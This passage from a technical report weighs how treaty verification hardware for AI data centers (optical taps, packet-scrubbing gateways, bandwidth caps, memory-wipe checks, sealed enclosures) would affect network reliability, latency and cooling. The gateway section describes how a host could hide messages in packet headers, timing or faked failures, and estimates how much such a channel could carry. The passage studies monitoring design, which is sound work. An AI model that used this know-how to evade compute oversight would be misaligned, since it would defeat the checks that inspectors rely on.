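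| Ordinary detector with signal correction, 112 gigabaud (Declercq) | −4.8 dBm | −5.5 to −2.5 dB | −8.5 to −5.5 dB |

An avalanche photodiode, which multiplies the current the light produces, can read a 90/10 tap at today's speeds. Cankaya considers a 95/5 tap feasible too, but by the datasheet figure the transmitter must be stronger than about 1.2 dBm. At 112 gigabaud, the ordinary detector cannot read either tap, and Cankaya expects the monitor to need an optical amplifier.

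A monitor that can't read its signal does no harm to the host's traffic, but the inspecting party may then ask for a larger share of the light. Going from 95/5 to 80/20 would give the monitor four times as much light but weaken the live signal by another 0.75 dB. It would be safer to fix the ratio in the agreement and have the inspecting party pay for a better receiver or an amplifier on its own side of the splitter.

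### Links that mostly rule out a passive tap

Multimode fiber has a core about 50 microns wide, compared with about 9 for single-mode, and works with cheaper lasers. Operators often use it for short links inside a pod. The loss budget for a 400G multimode link is only 1.8 dB according to Fluke Networks, or 1.9 dB according to Bernstein. Over 100 meters, the fiber loses 0.3 dB and four connections lose another 1.4 dB, which leaves only 0.1 to 0.2 dB.

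By the thresholds in Cankaya's note, no 400G multimode tap can be better than marginal, because a 95/5 tap would leave less than 1.4 dB even on a link with no connections and almost no fiber, although the note's summary lists a multimode tap as feasible at 95/5 with direct cabling. In Siemon's worked example of a multimode link with a 70/30 tap, the loss is 3.20 dB, well over the 400G limit. The monitor's copy can't be boosted, because no suitable amplifier exists at the wavelength these links use.

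The host could replace multimode links with single-mode ones. Cankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1% to the data center's total cost if the host specifies single-mode when ordering, and about 1% if it retrofits later. A retrofit would require replacing hundreds of transceivers in every 256-GPU unit, which is much more disruptive than adding the splitters. The problem should shrink over time, since the industry is already moving to single-mode fiber for its fastest links.

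Google's TPU pods leave little light for a tap. Their fibers carry light in both directions at the same wavelength, so each end needs a device called a circulator to separate incoming from outgoing light. The circulators lose a lot of light, and so do the optical switches that Google uses to rearrange connections. Monitoring only the links between pods could miss a large training run, because one pod can contain more than 9,000 chips and complete the run internally.

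Copper links can lose up to 45 dB at the latest speeds, so they need a powered tap. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect their 72 GPUs with copper, so passive taps can't capture traffic that stays inside the rack.

### The dimmest links in a large fleet

A budget describes one link under assumed conditions. A large cluster has tens of thousands of links, and some will already be much dimmer than the rest because of aging lasers, dirty connectors or poor installation.

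*Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters*, by John, He and colleagues, describes how Meta tracks the health of its transceivers throughout their service life. Cankaya reports the paper's figures for the lowest power that one type of transceiver received over a day. The "P1" value, presumably the level that 99% of the readings exceed, was −3.42 dBm. The weakest readings were below −8 dBm, which means those links received about a third as much light as a link at the P1 level.

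A tap would dim all of these links by the same number of decibels. Most would still work, but some at the bottom of the range would no longer get enough light. Cankaya therefore expects even 0.5 dB of added loss to measurably increase the failure rate across a fleet, and recommends 95/5 splitters where possible. The note gives 0.5 dB as the loss from a 90/10 tap, but that figure omits most of the 0.3 dB it assumes for splices and imperfections. With the full 0.3 dB included, a 95/5 tap would lose 0.5 dB and a 90/10 tap somewhat more, so Cankaya's argument applies even to the recommended 95/5 splitters.

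The reasoning is sound, but the data don't show how many links would fail. That depends on how close the weakest links already are to their receivers' limit, and Cankaya's figures don't include that limit. Meta also didn't add taps and measure the result.

A host can avoid much of this risk because modern transceivers report the power they receive. Before taps are installed, it could rank its links by received power and clean, repair or exclude the weakest. In a cluster the size of Llama 3's, with about 33,000 links, the weakest 1% would be about 330 links, a manageable number. Dealing with them would probably help more than choosing 95/5 taps over 90/10 taps, which reduces the loss by only about a quarter of a decibel.

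### Link flaps and the annual interruption rate

A link flap is a network link that drops and comes back, often within seconds. Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*, an interview with Cisco executive Bill Gartner, lists bad connections, dirty connectors and noise among the causes. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) adds that a dust particle drifting through the light path inside a transceiver can cause a flap. A tapped link has less light in reserve, so a smaller disturbance can interrupt it.

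Flaps are much more common than dead transceivers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reproduces an industry slide whose projection assumes that each transceiver has one hard failure per 10 million hours but one flap per 300,000 hours. At these rates, which are assumed rather than measured, a transceiver has about a 0.09% chance of dying and a 2.9% chance of flapping over a year.

Counting broken parts would therefore miss most of the harm a tap could do. A splitter might last for decades while the link it dims drops and reconnects every week. According to Cankaya, Meta proposes tracking the annual interruption rate of links instead of the rate at which technicians replace transceivers. In Converge Digest's *Meta's Drew Alduino on AI Networking Reliability Walls*, Alduino likewise argues that link interruptions matter more than component failures. An agreement could use the same measure to compare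 tapped and untapped links.

A few bad links can cause most of a cluster's flaps. By the slide's assumptions, the roughly 65,000 transceivers in a cluster the size of Llama 3's would flap about five times a day. If taps made one link in a thousand flap once a day, they would add 33 flaps a day, more than six times the original number.

Training runs survive some flaps. At the projected rate of five a day, Llama 3 would have had about 280 flaps in 54 days, but Meta attributed only 35 interruptions to switches and cables. Either the projection is too pessimistic for that cluster or the run survived most of its flaps. *SHIFT* (2025) cites Alibaba data in which 6.7% of all training failures were attributed to optics. Gartner told Data Center Frontier that a GPU cluster can lose up to 40% of its efficiency to flaps. The estimate came from Cisco's customers, and Cisco has an interest in repeating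 it because it sells transceivers.

Newer networks can tolerate flaps much better. Araujo and colleagues describe training clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft that divide each network card's connection among several parallel networks and spread the data over many paths. The effect of a flap then depends on where it happens:

| Location of the flap | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Between two switches | Almost none; repairs are a low priority |
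| Transceiver on the switch nearest the machines | In one 50,000-GPU run, speed fell by about 25% for a minute, then recovered |
| Transceiver on a machine's own network card | All of the card's links drop and its connections fail, though this is rare |

The safest place for a tap in such a network is therefore between switches. Cankaya also expects these links to be the lowest practical level for taps inside most pods. However, a monitor on one link would give the inspecting party only scattered packets from each transfer.

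A link that is too dim can also lose some of its data while staying connected. The software handles this well when the link is between two switches. When Araujo and colleagues made one path lose 20% of its packets, the software immediately moved the traffic to another path and kept the full speed. But if the link is between a machine and its first switch, the software can't reliably tell which end has the problem. The operators find such faults with a separate program that tests every link in the network each millisecond. A host without a similar tool might notice only that training has become slower.

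### Dirt, bends and unplugged cables

To fit a tap, a technician has to unplug the cable or cut the fiber, and either can do more damage than the splitter. Bernstein warns that one speck of dust can block all the light in a single-mode fiber. The international inspection standard allows no scratches or defects on a single-mode core and up to four small defects on a multimode core. Bending a fiber too tightly, which is easy to do in a crowded rack, also lets light escape.

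With 33,000 links, unplugging both ends of every cable would mean handling about 66,000 plugs. If technicians left one in a thousand dirty, the host would have about 66 newly weakened links. They would probably also disturb cables they weren't working on. Araujo and colleagues treat it as inevitable that repairing one link will make neighboring links flap. Cisco warns that intermittent optical faults can take hours to diagnose.

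Fluke Networks recommends inspecting every connector before plugging it in and cleaning it if necessary. The host should also record the received power before and after installing the tap. A 95/5 tap should lower the power by about 0.5 dB and a 90/10 tap by about 0.8 dB. If it falls by 2 dB, the likely cause is dirt, a tight bend or a bad splice, which the technician can fix before the link goes back into service.

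The loss also depends on how the tap joins the cable. Cankaya assumes that technicians splice it in, which loses about 0.1 dB. Two plug-in connections would instead lose about 0.7 dB, bringing the total loss from a 90/10 tap to nearly 1.4 dB. But splicing on site means cutting the host's cable. The best compromise is probably a new cable with the splitters already spliced in at the factory. The host can test it in advance, swap it in, and keep the old cable nearby as a backup.

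In a network like OpenAI's, technicians could install taps on links between switches without stopping a training run, since the software already routes around links under repair. Before they tapped the link to a machine's only network transceiver, the host would have to take that machine out of the run. CommScope advises designing taps into a data center from the start because retrofitting them to fast links can be complicated.

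### "Without introducing a point of failure"

Net Optics, which made network taps, promised in a user manual that they allow monitoring "without introducing a point of failure." NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* advertises "uninterrupted, lossless" access to links of up to 400G.

The claims are fair about the electronics, since a power cut or software bug in the monitor doesn't interrupt the live link. But the light still has to pass through the splitter and its splices, and a break in any of them stops the traffic in that fiber.

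Net Optics was also writing about networks of up to 10 gigabits per second, when links had more light to spare. Fluke Networks gives a loss budget of 2.9 dB for a 10-gigabit multimode link, compared with 1.8 dB at 400 gigabits. NEOX says its 70/30 splitter typically takes about 2 dB from the live link, which is more than the whole 400-gigabit budget. "Lossless" can therefore only refer to the data, and only if the link has enough light left to carry it.

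A host could ask the supplier to back these claims by guaranteeing a maximum loss for every splitter, measured at the factory, and a limit on how much more often tapped links may flap (repeatedly drop and reconnect) than untapped links in the same building.

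## Active taps, gateways and added delay

An active tap receives network traffic, copies it and sends it on. The traffic passes through powered electronics, so a failed power supply or a software bug can cut the link. Active taps also add delay. Chatbot users would hardly notice it, but a few microseconds added to each message between machines can slow a training cluster.

The evidence here comes from design papers, bench tests, small prototypes and calculations. Nobody has published measurements of a treaty gateway carrying a data center's live traffic.

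### What happens to a packet

Inside the device, a detector turns the incoming light into an electrical signal, and a processor converts that signal into bits. The device stores each packet, reads its headers, makes any copies or changes, and queues it for the laser that sends it on.

Storing a packet takes as long as the packet takes to arrive. For 1,500 bytes on a 400-gigabit link:

1,500 × 8 ÷ 400 billion = 30 nanoseconds

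On a 10-gigabit link it takes 1.2 microseconds. Waiting in the queue can take much longer, and the wait varies with traffic.

If packets arrive faster than the device can handle them, its memory fills up and it drops some. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of a 32-core server that hashed traffic from a 400-gigabit link. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more when it used the faster algorithms, but no algorithm kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. A 400-gigabit network card with its own hashing hardware reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

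Amodo Design intends the hasher to work on a copy of the traffic, so an overload would only leave gaps in the inspecting party's record. An overloaded inline device would drop the host's own packets. An active tap should therefore do as little as possible in the live path and hash a copy.

Cankaya warns that a device that only delays and resends raw bits may cut packets in half, which would cripple the link. The device therefore needs enough logic to recognize where each packet starts and ends.

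### The Secure Gateway Device

The most elaborate proposal is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues would place between a data center and the outside world to keep the host from hiding messages in ordinary traffic.

The gateway first writes random values over the header fields that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. It records each change in a table so that it can reverse the change when the reply comes back. It also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information. Finally, it hashes the contents for the inspecting party.

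Holding packets takes memory. With a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link, the gateway may hold:

100 billion × 0.01 ÷ 8 = 125 megabytes

If the gateway crashes, the packets it is holding are lost, though most senders will retransmit them. Losing its table of port mappings is worse, because a gateway that restarts with an empty table can't match replies to the original ports, so open connections break even if it is back within seconds. A bypass switch wouldn't save those connections, because the packets would arrive with the wrong port numbers. A standby gateway can take over smoothly only if it has a current copy of the table. Copying the table continuously should be feasible, since at about 200 bytes per connection, 200,000 connections need only 40 megabytes.

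The gateway also depends on the random values, which the host and the inspecting party generate jointly in advance so that neither can use them to send a hidden message. If either party's generator fails, the gateway eventually runs out of values and can't open new connections. A reserve of several days' worth would leave time to repair the generator.

One optional gateway feature would deliberately disrupt service. A host could send a hidden signal by faking hardware failures, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could obscure the signal by adding its own fake failures. Some users would then lose their answers partway through. By the paper's worst-case estimate, the hidden channel carries only about 1,000 bits a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which seems a weak reason to interrupt paying customers. A host that accepted this feature should at least insist on a daily limit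 and a log of the gateway's fake failures.

The paper also recommends sending at least 10 tokens (short pieces of text) in each message, because the inspecting party might be able to guess shorter messages from their hashes. At 30 milliseconds per token, users would see the first words about 270 milliseconds later. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent such guessing without this delay.

The team has only simulated the gateway in software, at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. However, other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, so a gateway could probably reach that speed.

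### Delay at the edge of the data center

A language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. At 30 milliseconds per token, an answer of 500 tokens takes 15 seconds. If the gateway holds traffic for 10 milliseconds in each direction, the answer finishes 20 milliseconds later, an increase of about 0.1%. Holding it for 100 milliseconds each way would add only 1.3%. Every token arrives late by the same amount, so the delay doesn't build up over the answer.

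The gateway's delay adds up when an AI agent makes many requests to outside tools and waits for each reply. Over 200 such requests, a delay of 10 milliseconds each way would add 4 seconds, and 100 milliseconds each way would add 40. A host that sells agents would therefore want a short delay window.

### Delay between machines

According to Cankaya's system overview, one machine in the cluster can read another's memory in 1 to 2 microseconds, round trip. A 10-millisecond wait is 5,000 to 10,000 times as long, so the Secure Gateway Device could not be used on the compute network. A simpler active tap might add only nanoseconds or a few microseconds.

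The effect on training depends on the size of the messages. Suppose 256 machines combine their gradients in a ring, with each machine passing pieces of data to the next. The time for this collective operation is roughly:

time = 2 × (N − 1) × (a + S ÷ (N × B))

N is the number of machines, a is the fixed delay per step, S is the amount of data to combine, and B is the speed of each link. With 256 machines, there are 510 steps. If the fixed delay is 5 microseconds and each link carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, combining 1 megabyte takes 2.6 milliseconds, nearly all of it fixed delay. Combining 10 gigabytes takes 401 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving data.

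An active tap on each link of the ring adds its delay 510 times:

| Delay added per step | Total added | Increase for 1 MB | Increase for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nanoseconds | 31 microseconds | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 microsecond | 0.51 milliseconds | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 microseconds | 5.1 milliseconds | 197% | 1.3% |
| 10 milliseconds | 5.1 seconds | About 2,000 times as long | About 14 times as long |

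For small messages, the software often uses methods with fewer steps. This reduces both the original time and the added delay, so the percentage slowdown stays similar. A tap that adds a microsecond could be tolerable for large gradient exchanges, but it would noticeably slow work that depends on many small exchanges.

Variable delay is harder to tolerate than fixed delay because every machine has to wait for the slowest one. If each of 256 taps independently has a 1% chance of holding up its packet during an exchange, the chance that at least one does is 92%. A single dropped or out-of-order packet can also force retries that make the whole job take longer, according to *Testing Networks for AI*, an article by the test company Tolly.

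### Retimers on copper links

A copper tap could use a retimer, a chip that reads a weakened electrical signal and sends out a clean one. Cankaya puts the delay at about 60 nanoseconds per hop for current chips and expects it to be higher on the newest links.

That would probably not slow inference much. Suppose a model needs 200 exchanges between chips to produce one token, and each exchange passes through four retimers in turn:

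200 × 4 × 60 nanoseconds = 48 microseconds

The added delay is 0.16% of the time needed to generate a token that takes 30 milliseconds. The number of retimers is a bigger concern. A rack like Nvidia's NVL72 contains thousands of copper cables, and each retimer needs power and gives off heat in a crowded space.

Semtech's *High-Speed Connectivity for AI, Cloud and Enterprise Networks*, a manufacturer's page, advertises faster chips, analog equalizers that add less than 0.1 nanoseconds of delay. These boost the signal without recovering the bits, so they have no digital copy to send to a monitor. Ordinary retimers do recover the bits, but their makers would have to add an output for a monitor.

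Cankaya's alternative is to modify the switch chip that the copper cables already connect to. The switch already handles the data, so it could copy a sample without delaying the original. This is clearly the better option for the host, but only the switch's manufacturer can provide it.

### Devices that cap bandwidth

A bandwidth limiter slows or drops traffic above an agreed rate, without needing to read it. It is meant to allow inference but not large training runs.

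MIRI tested the idea on two machines with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while inference with a language model averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. A cap of 1 megabyte per second was therefore far above the average inference traffic and far below the training traffic. The prototype used software that measured traffic every 15 seconds and could raise an alert. This kind of monitor is much safer for the host than a hard cap because a false alarm leads to an inquiry and doesn't block the link.

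A hard cap could disrupt legitimate work. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to the request rate, one request per second would exceed the cap.

Loading a model is a bigger problem. MIRI found that it exceeded the cap at the start of each inference run. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so loading it through the cap would take:

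140 gigabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours

Loading DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would take more than 15 days under the cap. A host would need to keep a copy of the model on disks inside the group, or have a procedure for lifting the cap while a model loads. Without either, every crash that erased the model from memory would cause a long outage.

The cap also can't apply to user traffic without changing how the traffic is formatted. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs sends out about 96 megabytes per second, almost 100 times the cap. Most of this is packaging, because a common streaming format wraps each token in about 250 bytes of text. At two bytes per token, the same output would be under 0.8 megabytes per second. The host could send compact tokens through the limiter and add the packaging afterward.

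Another approach controls which chips may communicate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests replacing or repurposing each server's network card so that it sends data only to approved partners. This could interfere with switches that speed up collective operations by adding up gradients as the data passes through. The host would lose this speedup unless the switches had the same trusted hardware. The new cards would also have to support large operators' own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic.

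### The $100,000-a-day pod

A pod that reaches its users through a single gateway earns nothing while the gateway is down. Cankaya gives an example:

50 billion output tokens per day × $2 per million = $100,000 per day

That is about $4,200 an hour. The example is probably too high, because the same note elsewhere estimates that a 256-GPU pod produces 385,000 output tokens per second, or about 33 billion a day, which would earn about $67,000 a day. Both figures hold only if the pod is always busy and the host sells every token.

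Even at the lower figure, a spare gateway is worth buying. Cankaya expects tap hardware to cost less than $10,000 a unit and the pod to be worth about $10 million. Two gateways would cost at most 0.2% of the pod's value, which is about what the pod earns in five to seven hours. Without a spare, the host could lose $200,000 if a replacement had to come from the inspecting party's country and took two days.

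Cankaya expects reliability not to be an issue, because data center networks are more complicated and already reliable. This is reasonable for the hardware, especially with a spare. But years of use have exposed bugs in network switches, whereas the gateway would be new. Two identical gateways could also crash on the same unusual packet, in which case the spare wouldn't help.

### Power and firmware updates

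How to power the taps is an open question, but the simplest option is to use the same two feeds as the machines they monitor. If both feeds fail, the machines stop anyway, so losing the taps too adds little harm. A separate supply controlled by the inspecting party would be harder for the host to interfere with, but its failure could cut off a pod that still had power.

The tap should also keep running through the same brief voltage dips as the servers. Otherwise, a dip that leaves the servers running could restart the gateway and break every connection. The host could test this before installation by interrupting the tap's power for a few hundredths of a second.

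Firmware updates cause planned interruptions. If an update takes a pod's only gateway offline for 15 minutes, the pod loses about $1,000 at Cankaya's rate. The host can avoid most of this loss by sending new requests to other pods first, or by updating one gateway of a pair at a time. If an update affects the hashing, both parties have to switch versions together. The host recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving the building, so mismatched versions could look like a leak.

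Cankaya's system overview proposes giving the taps fixed functions and moving complicated analysis to a separate cluster, which would reduce the need for updates. Baker and colleagues also recommend simple, open designs that all parties have checked. But correcting a fault in fixed logic may require new hardware.

Faster networks may force replacements anyway. Amodo Design notes that links between racks run at 100 to 800 gigabits per second, with 1.6-terabit links arriving in 2026. Makers of commercial firewalls already have this problem. According to Tech Field Day's account of a Cisco presentation, Cisco's security switches could not handle the 400- and 800-gigabit traffic of newer AI systems, so the company is moving the firewall onto a card inside each server.

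### Memory checks that stop the machines

A memory wipe interrupts work even when nothing goes wrong. The host fills the memory with random data, and the inspecting party then asks for pieces of it from unpredictable locations. A machine that kept other data in those locations can't return the pieces in time.

All connected machines have to stop at the same time, because if they took turns, the host could move data from one to another. Cankaya's system overview estimates that checking a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, or hours if the check includes the disks.

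Amodo's tests show why disks take so long. A drive rated at 4,000 megabytes per second slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged only about 160 over a full terabyte. At that speed, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system take more than a day. At Amodo's estimated wipe times, monthly checks would cost a pod this much:

| Monthly check | Share of the year lost | Revenue lost per check at $100,000 a day |
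|---|---|---|
| Working memory only, 43 minutes | 0.1% | $3,000 |
| Including disks, 24 hours | 3.3% | $100,000 |

The interruption would last longer than the wipe itself, because the host has to start a stripped-down operating system beforehand, then reinstall the normal one and reload the model. If the wipe covers the disks, it also erases the local copy of the model, and downloading it again under a bandwidth cap could add another 39 hours. A training run would also need a checkpoint stored outside the wiped machines, because the wipe erases any copies in their memory.

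An active gateway could make an honest host fail the check. Amodo assumes that answers come back within 1 millisecond, so if the questions had to pass through a gateway that holds packets for 10 milliseconds, every answer would be late. The checking device therefore has to sit on the pod's side of the gateway.

### Stock exchanges and lawful interception

Stock exchanges are the best precedent for recording traffic accurately between parties that don't trust each other. Traders may try to hide what they are doing, and regulators need complete, timestamped records. Cankaya reports that capture devices in finance and national security run at 10 to 400 gigabits per second with negligible delay.

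Traders are at least as sensitive to delay as an AI cluster, so this is good evidence that a tap can be fast. But exchange equipment mainly copies and timestamps messages, and doesn't rewrite every header or hold packets for 10 milliseconds. Exchanges also close for part of the day and on weekends, which leaves time for repairs and updates, while a training run may continue for months.

Lawful interception, in which telecom companies copy communications for the police under a legal order, is even less similar. Cankaya's system overview cites a probe in use at roughly 100 American service providers. The probe passively monitors a copy of the traffic, so customers stay connected if it fails. Its use shows that companies will accept monitoring equipment in their networks, but it is little evidence of how reliable a gateway that all traffic must pass through would be.

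Google's Espresso system is closer to an active gateway, because its servers process live traffic between Google and the rest of the internet. Cankaya and colleagues cite 37 gigabits per second for one server, far more than the 0.8 gigabits per second that Cankaya expects from a 256-GPU pod. But Google controls the whole system and can repair or update it without a rival government's permission.

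## Enclosures, seals, cooling and repairs

Although an enclosure carries no power or data, it can stop the machines inside it if it restricts air or coolant, or delays technicians or firefighters. Nobody has published tests of a treaty enclosure around working AI racks. The closest evidence comes from a radio telescope that keeps its GPUs in metal rooms, a laboratory test of what happens when coolant pumps stop, and trials of seals at nuclear plants.

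### MIRI's example design

MIRI's May 2026 example design includes the power-line filters and a sheet-metal enclosure with maintenance doors that covers at least five sides of an eight-rack pod. Cables, cooling water and air pass through ducts that each make at least two right-angle turns, with honeycomb mesh as a further barrier. Metal sheets also separate the racks. The cooling water falls through open air into a clear plastic tank, so the water in the pipes doesn't form a continuous column.

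The steel for a pod costs under $450 before fabrication, a tiny share of the $35,000 to $150,000 that MIRI estimates for all of the pod's parts. The pod uses about 68 square meters of 1-millimeter sheet, which weighs roughly 530 kilograms.

The design gives no figures for airflow or pressure. MIRI acknowledges that AI racks need a lot of air, heavy power cables and many fibers, which would complicate a high-grade shielded room, so it chose simpler ducts.

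Each rack would stand on a plate of tempered glass, which shatters all at once if something chips its edge. The rack would then drop, and a loaded rack can weigh more than a tonne, so the host should run a separate test to check that the drop does not pull on the coolant hoses.

### Getting air through the walls

Liquid-cooled racks usually need some air too. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from the American association of cooling engineers, explains that the liquid typically cools only the main processors, while fans cool everything else. The heat that air removes is:

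heat = air density × specific heat × airflow × temperature rise

Suppose a 130-kilowatt rack gives off 20 kilowatts to the air, which may warm by 15 °C on its way through. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter and a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree, so:

airflow = 20,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 1.1 cubic meters per second

Eight such racks need 8.8 cubic meters of air per second. At 2.5 meters per second, that flow requires an inlet of 3.5 square meters, about the size of two doorways, and an outlet of the same size.

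A builder short of space will want smaller ducts, but every bend costs pressure:

pressure lost per bend ≈ 1.2 × ½ × air density × speed²

The large ducts, with two bends on the way in and two on the way out, lose about 18 pascals of pressure. Ducts with half the cross-sectional area double the air's speed and lose 72 pascals. If the racks alone need 150 pascals, the large ducts add 12% to the resistance and the small ones add 48%. The table is based on the assumption that the fans produce the same pressure as before, which makes airflow inversely proportional to the square root of the resistance.

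| Added resistance | Airflow at the same fan speed | Temperature rise of the air | Fan speed needed to restore the airflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.0 °C | 100% |
| 12% (large ducts) | 94% | 15.9 °C | 106% |
| 48% (small ducts) | 82% | 18.2 °C | 122% |
| 100% (small ducts and a dusty honeycomb) | 71% | 21.2 °C | 141% |

Most fans produce slightly more pressure as the flow falls, so the real loss would be somewhat smaller. But fans already running at 90% of their top speed can make up for only about 23% more resistance. The host could add booster fans in the ducts, though these would be inline devices and need two power feeds.

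The sheets between racks are less of a problem, because most servers draw air in at the front and blow it out at the back. The enclosure as a whole suits the newest racks best, since some of them transfer nearly all their heat to liquid. It suits older halls least, because a rack with 40 kilowatts of air-cooled servers would need twice the airflow calculated above.

### A radio telescope's GPU rooms

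The CHIME radio telescope in British Columbia has run GPUs inside metal enclosures since 2017 to keep their radio noise away from its antennas. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (Denman, Renard et al., 2020) describes 256 GPU servers in two shielded rooms, each built into a shipping container. Each room is quite similar to MIRI's design, with a door, a honeycomb vent, filters on the power supply and narrow metal tubes for the fibers.

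The telescope's engineers rejected refrigerated air, partly because they would have had to move large volumes of it through the shielding. Liquid carries the heat out instead, and a radiator on the front of each server cools the air in the room.

This works for most of the year. But the maker of the heat exchangers relied on flawed simulations, which predicted a temperature gap of 0.2 °C per kilowatt. The measured gap was 1.24 °C per kilowatt, or nearly 9 °C for a typical rack. As a result, the air in the rooms is about 14 °C warmer than outdoors, and the system has to stop around midday in the hottest weeks to protect its more sensitive parts.

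The CHIME telescope's racks use about 7 kilowatts each, less than a fifteenth of what a current AI rack uses. CHIME is good evidence that GPUs can work in a metal room for years, but not that eight of the latest racks could. Before accepting an enclosure, a host should run the pod at full power in hot weather with the doors closed.

Cold weather can also cause water to condense inside the enclosure. *A GPU-based Correlator X-engine Implemented on the CHIME Pathfinder* (2015), which covers a smaller prototype, describes a valve that sends some of the warm coolant straight back to the servers in winter to keep the pipes above the dew point.

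### What an open tank does to a coolant loop

In the example above, liquid removes the other 110 kilowatts from each rack. Alliance Chemical, a coolant supplier, gives a rule of about 1.5 liters per minute for each kilowatt if the coolant warms by 10 °C, which agrees with the heat formula for water. At that rate, eight racks need about 1,320 liters per minute, or 22 liters per second.

In a closed loop, the pump only has to overcome friction, because the weight of the water coming down balances the weight of the water going up. Water that falls into an open tank loses its pressure, and another pump has to restore it. For a pressure of 3 bar (300,000 pascals) and a pump that is 60% efficient:

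pump power = 300,000 × 0.022 ÷ 0.6 = 11 kilowatts

That is only about 1% of the pod's power. The bigger concern is that all eight racks now depend on one more pump. If the pump stops while water keeps arriving, a tank with 500 liters of spare room overflows after 23 seconds. A float valve can prevent the overflow by shutting off the inflow, but this also stops the cooling.

Falling water also picks up air. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarizes a bulletin that warns of this problem. Air makes the coolant carry away less heat, speeds up corrosion and causes cavitation, in which bubbles form and collapse inside the pumps. These problems may appear only weeks after startup, because dissolved air comes out of the coolant most readily at temperatures the loop may reach only under heavy load.

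Most of these loops contain about 25% propylene glycol. Water evaporates from an open tank faster than glycol does, so the mixture would slowly thicken and the pumps would have to work harder. Dust and microbes could also get in and clog the fine channels in the plates that cool the chips.

The tank should therefore stay out of the loop that touches the chips. If the coolant distribution unit is inside the enclosure, the tank can go on the other side of its heat exchanger, in the building's water supply. The chips' own loop stays closed and keeps circulating if the tank fails, although it warms up. With 1,000 liters in that loop:

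880,000 watts ÷ (1,000 × 4,180) ≈ 0.2 °C per second

The coolant would be 10 °C warmer after about 48 seconds. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates a chip's temperature as the temperature of the arriving coolant plus a fixed amount for each watt of heat, so the chips would also be about 10 °C hotter.

### How quickly chips overheat

There is even less time if the coolant stops flowing altogether. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both pumps in a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers and measured how long the hottest processors took to throttle, or slow down to avoid damage.

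| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

At full load, colder coolant added 11 seconds to the time available to respond to a cooling failure. ASHRAE puts the available time for air-cooled servers at 5 to 10 minutes, and warns that backup systems in existing buildings may react too slowly for liquid cooling.

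The test dates from 2017 and used processors of up to 160 watts. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) lists each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 at 1,200 watts. If the GPU's cooling plate stores as much heat as a kilogram of copper, it warms by about 3 °C per second when coolant stops flowing, and a chip running 30 °C below its throttling temperature throttles after about 10 seconds. Supermicro (2026), which sells cooling-control software, warns that a pressure drop of 1 to 2 pounds per square inch can cause throttling or hardware failure within seconds. The company may be exaggerating to sell its software, but the calculation suggests that a complete loss of flow could cause throttling almost that quickly.

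Throttling protects the chip but slows the whole training run. If the temperature keeps rising, the machines shut down.

No technician could reach a pump behind a sealed door in 10 seconds, so the response to a pump failure has to be automatic. Alkharabsheh and colleagues found that about 68% of the flow remained when one of two pumps stopped, so a second running pump is more useful than a spare in storage. According to ASHRAE, cooling pumps typically have no battery backup. Any pump added for treaty equipment should have it. Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that the association's 2024 guidance recommends storing more cold water and planning how to move work elsewhere before the chips throttle.

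The host also needs cooling data from inside the enclosure. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* notes that chip temperatures can stay steady even when a filter is clogged or a pump is close to its limit. Flow and pressure readings reveal these problems earlier, so the agreement should allow a monitored cable to carry those readings out of the enclosure continuously.

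### The CME trading halt of November 2025

On the night of November 27, 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The outage lasted more than 10 hours and affected markets from Tokyo to London. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that it was over 38 °C inside the data center, despite the cold weather outside.

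The building never lost power. Its operator, CyrusOne, said staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, and several chillers eventually failed.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential report on the causes, which shows that CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 that morning, more than 16 hours before CME announced the halt. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because it expected a short outage based on the information it had. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reports that CyrusOne has since strengthened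 the site's backup cooling.

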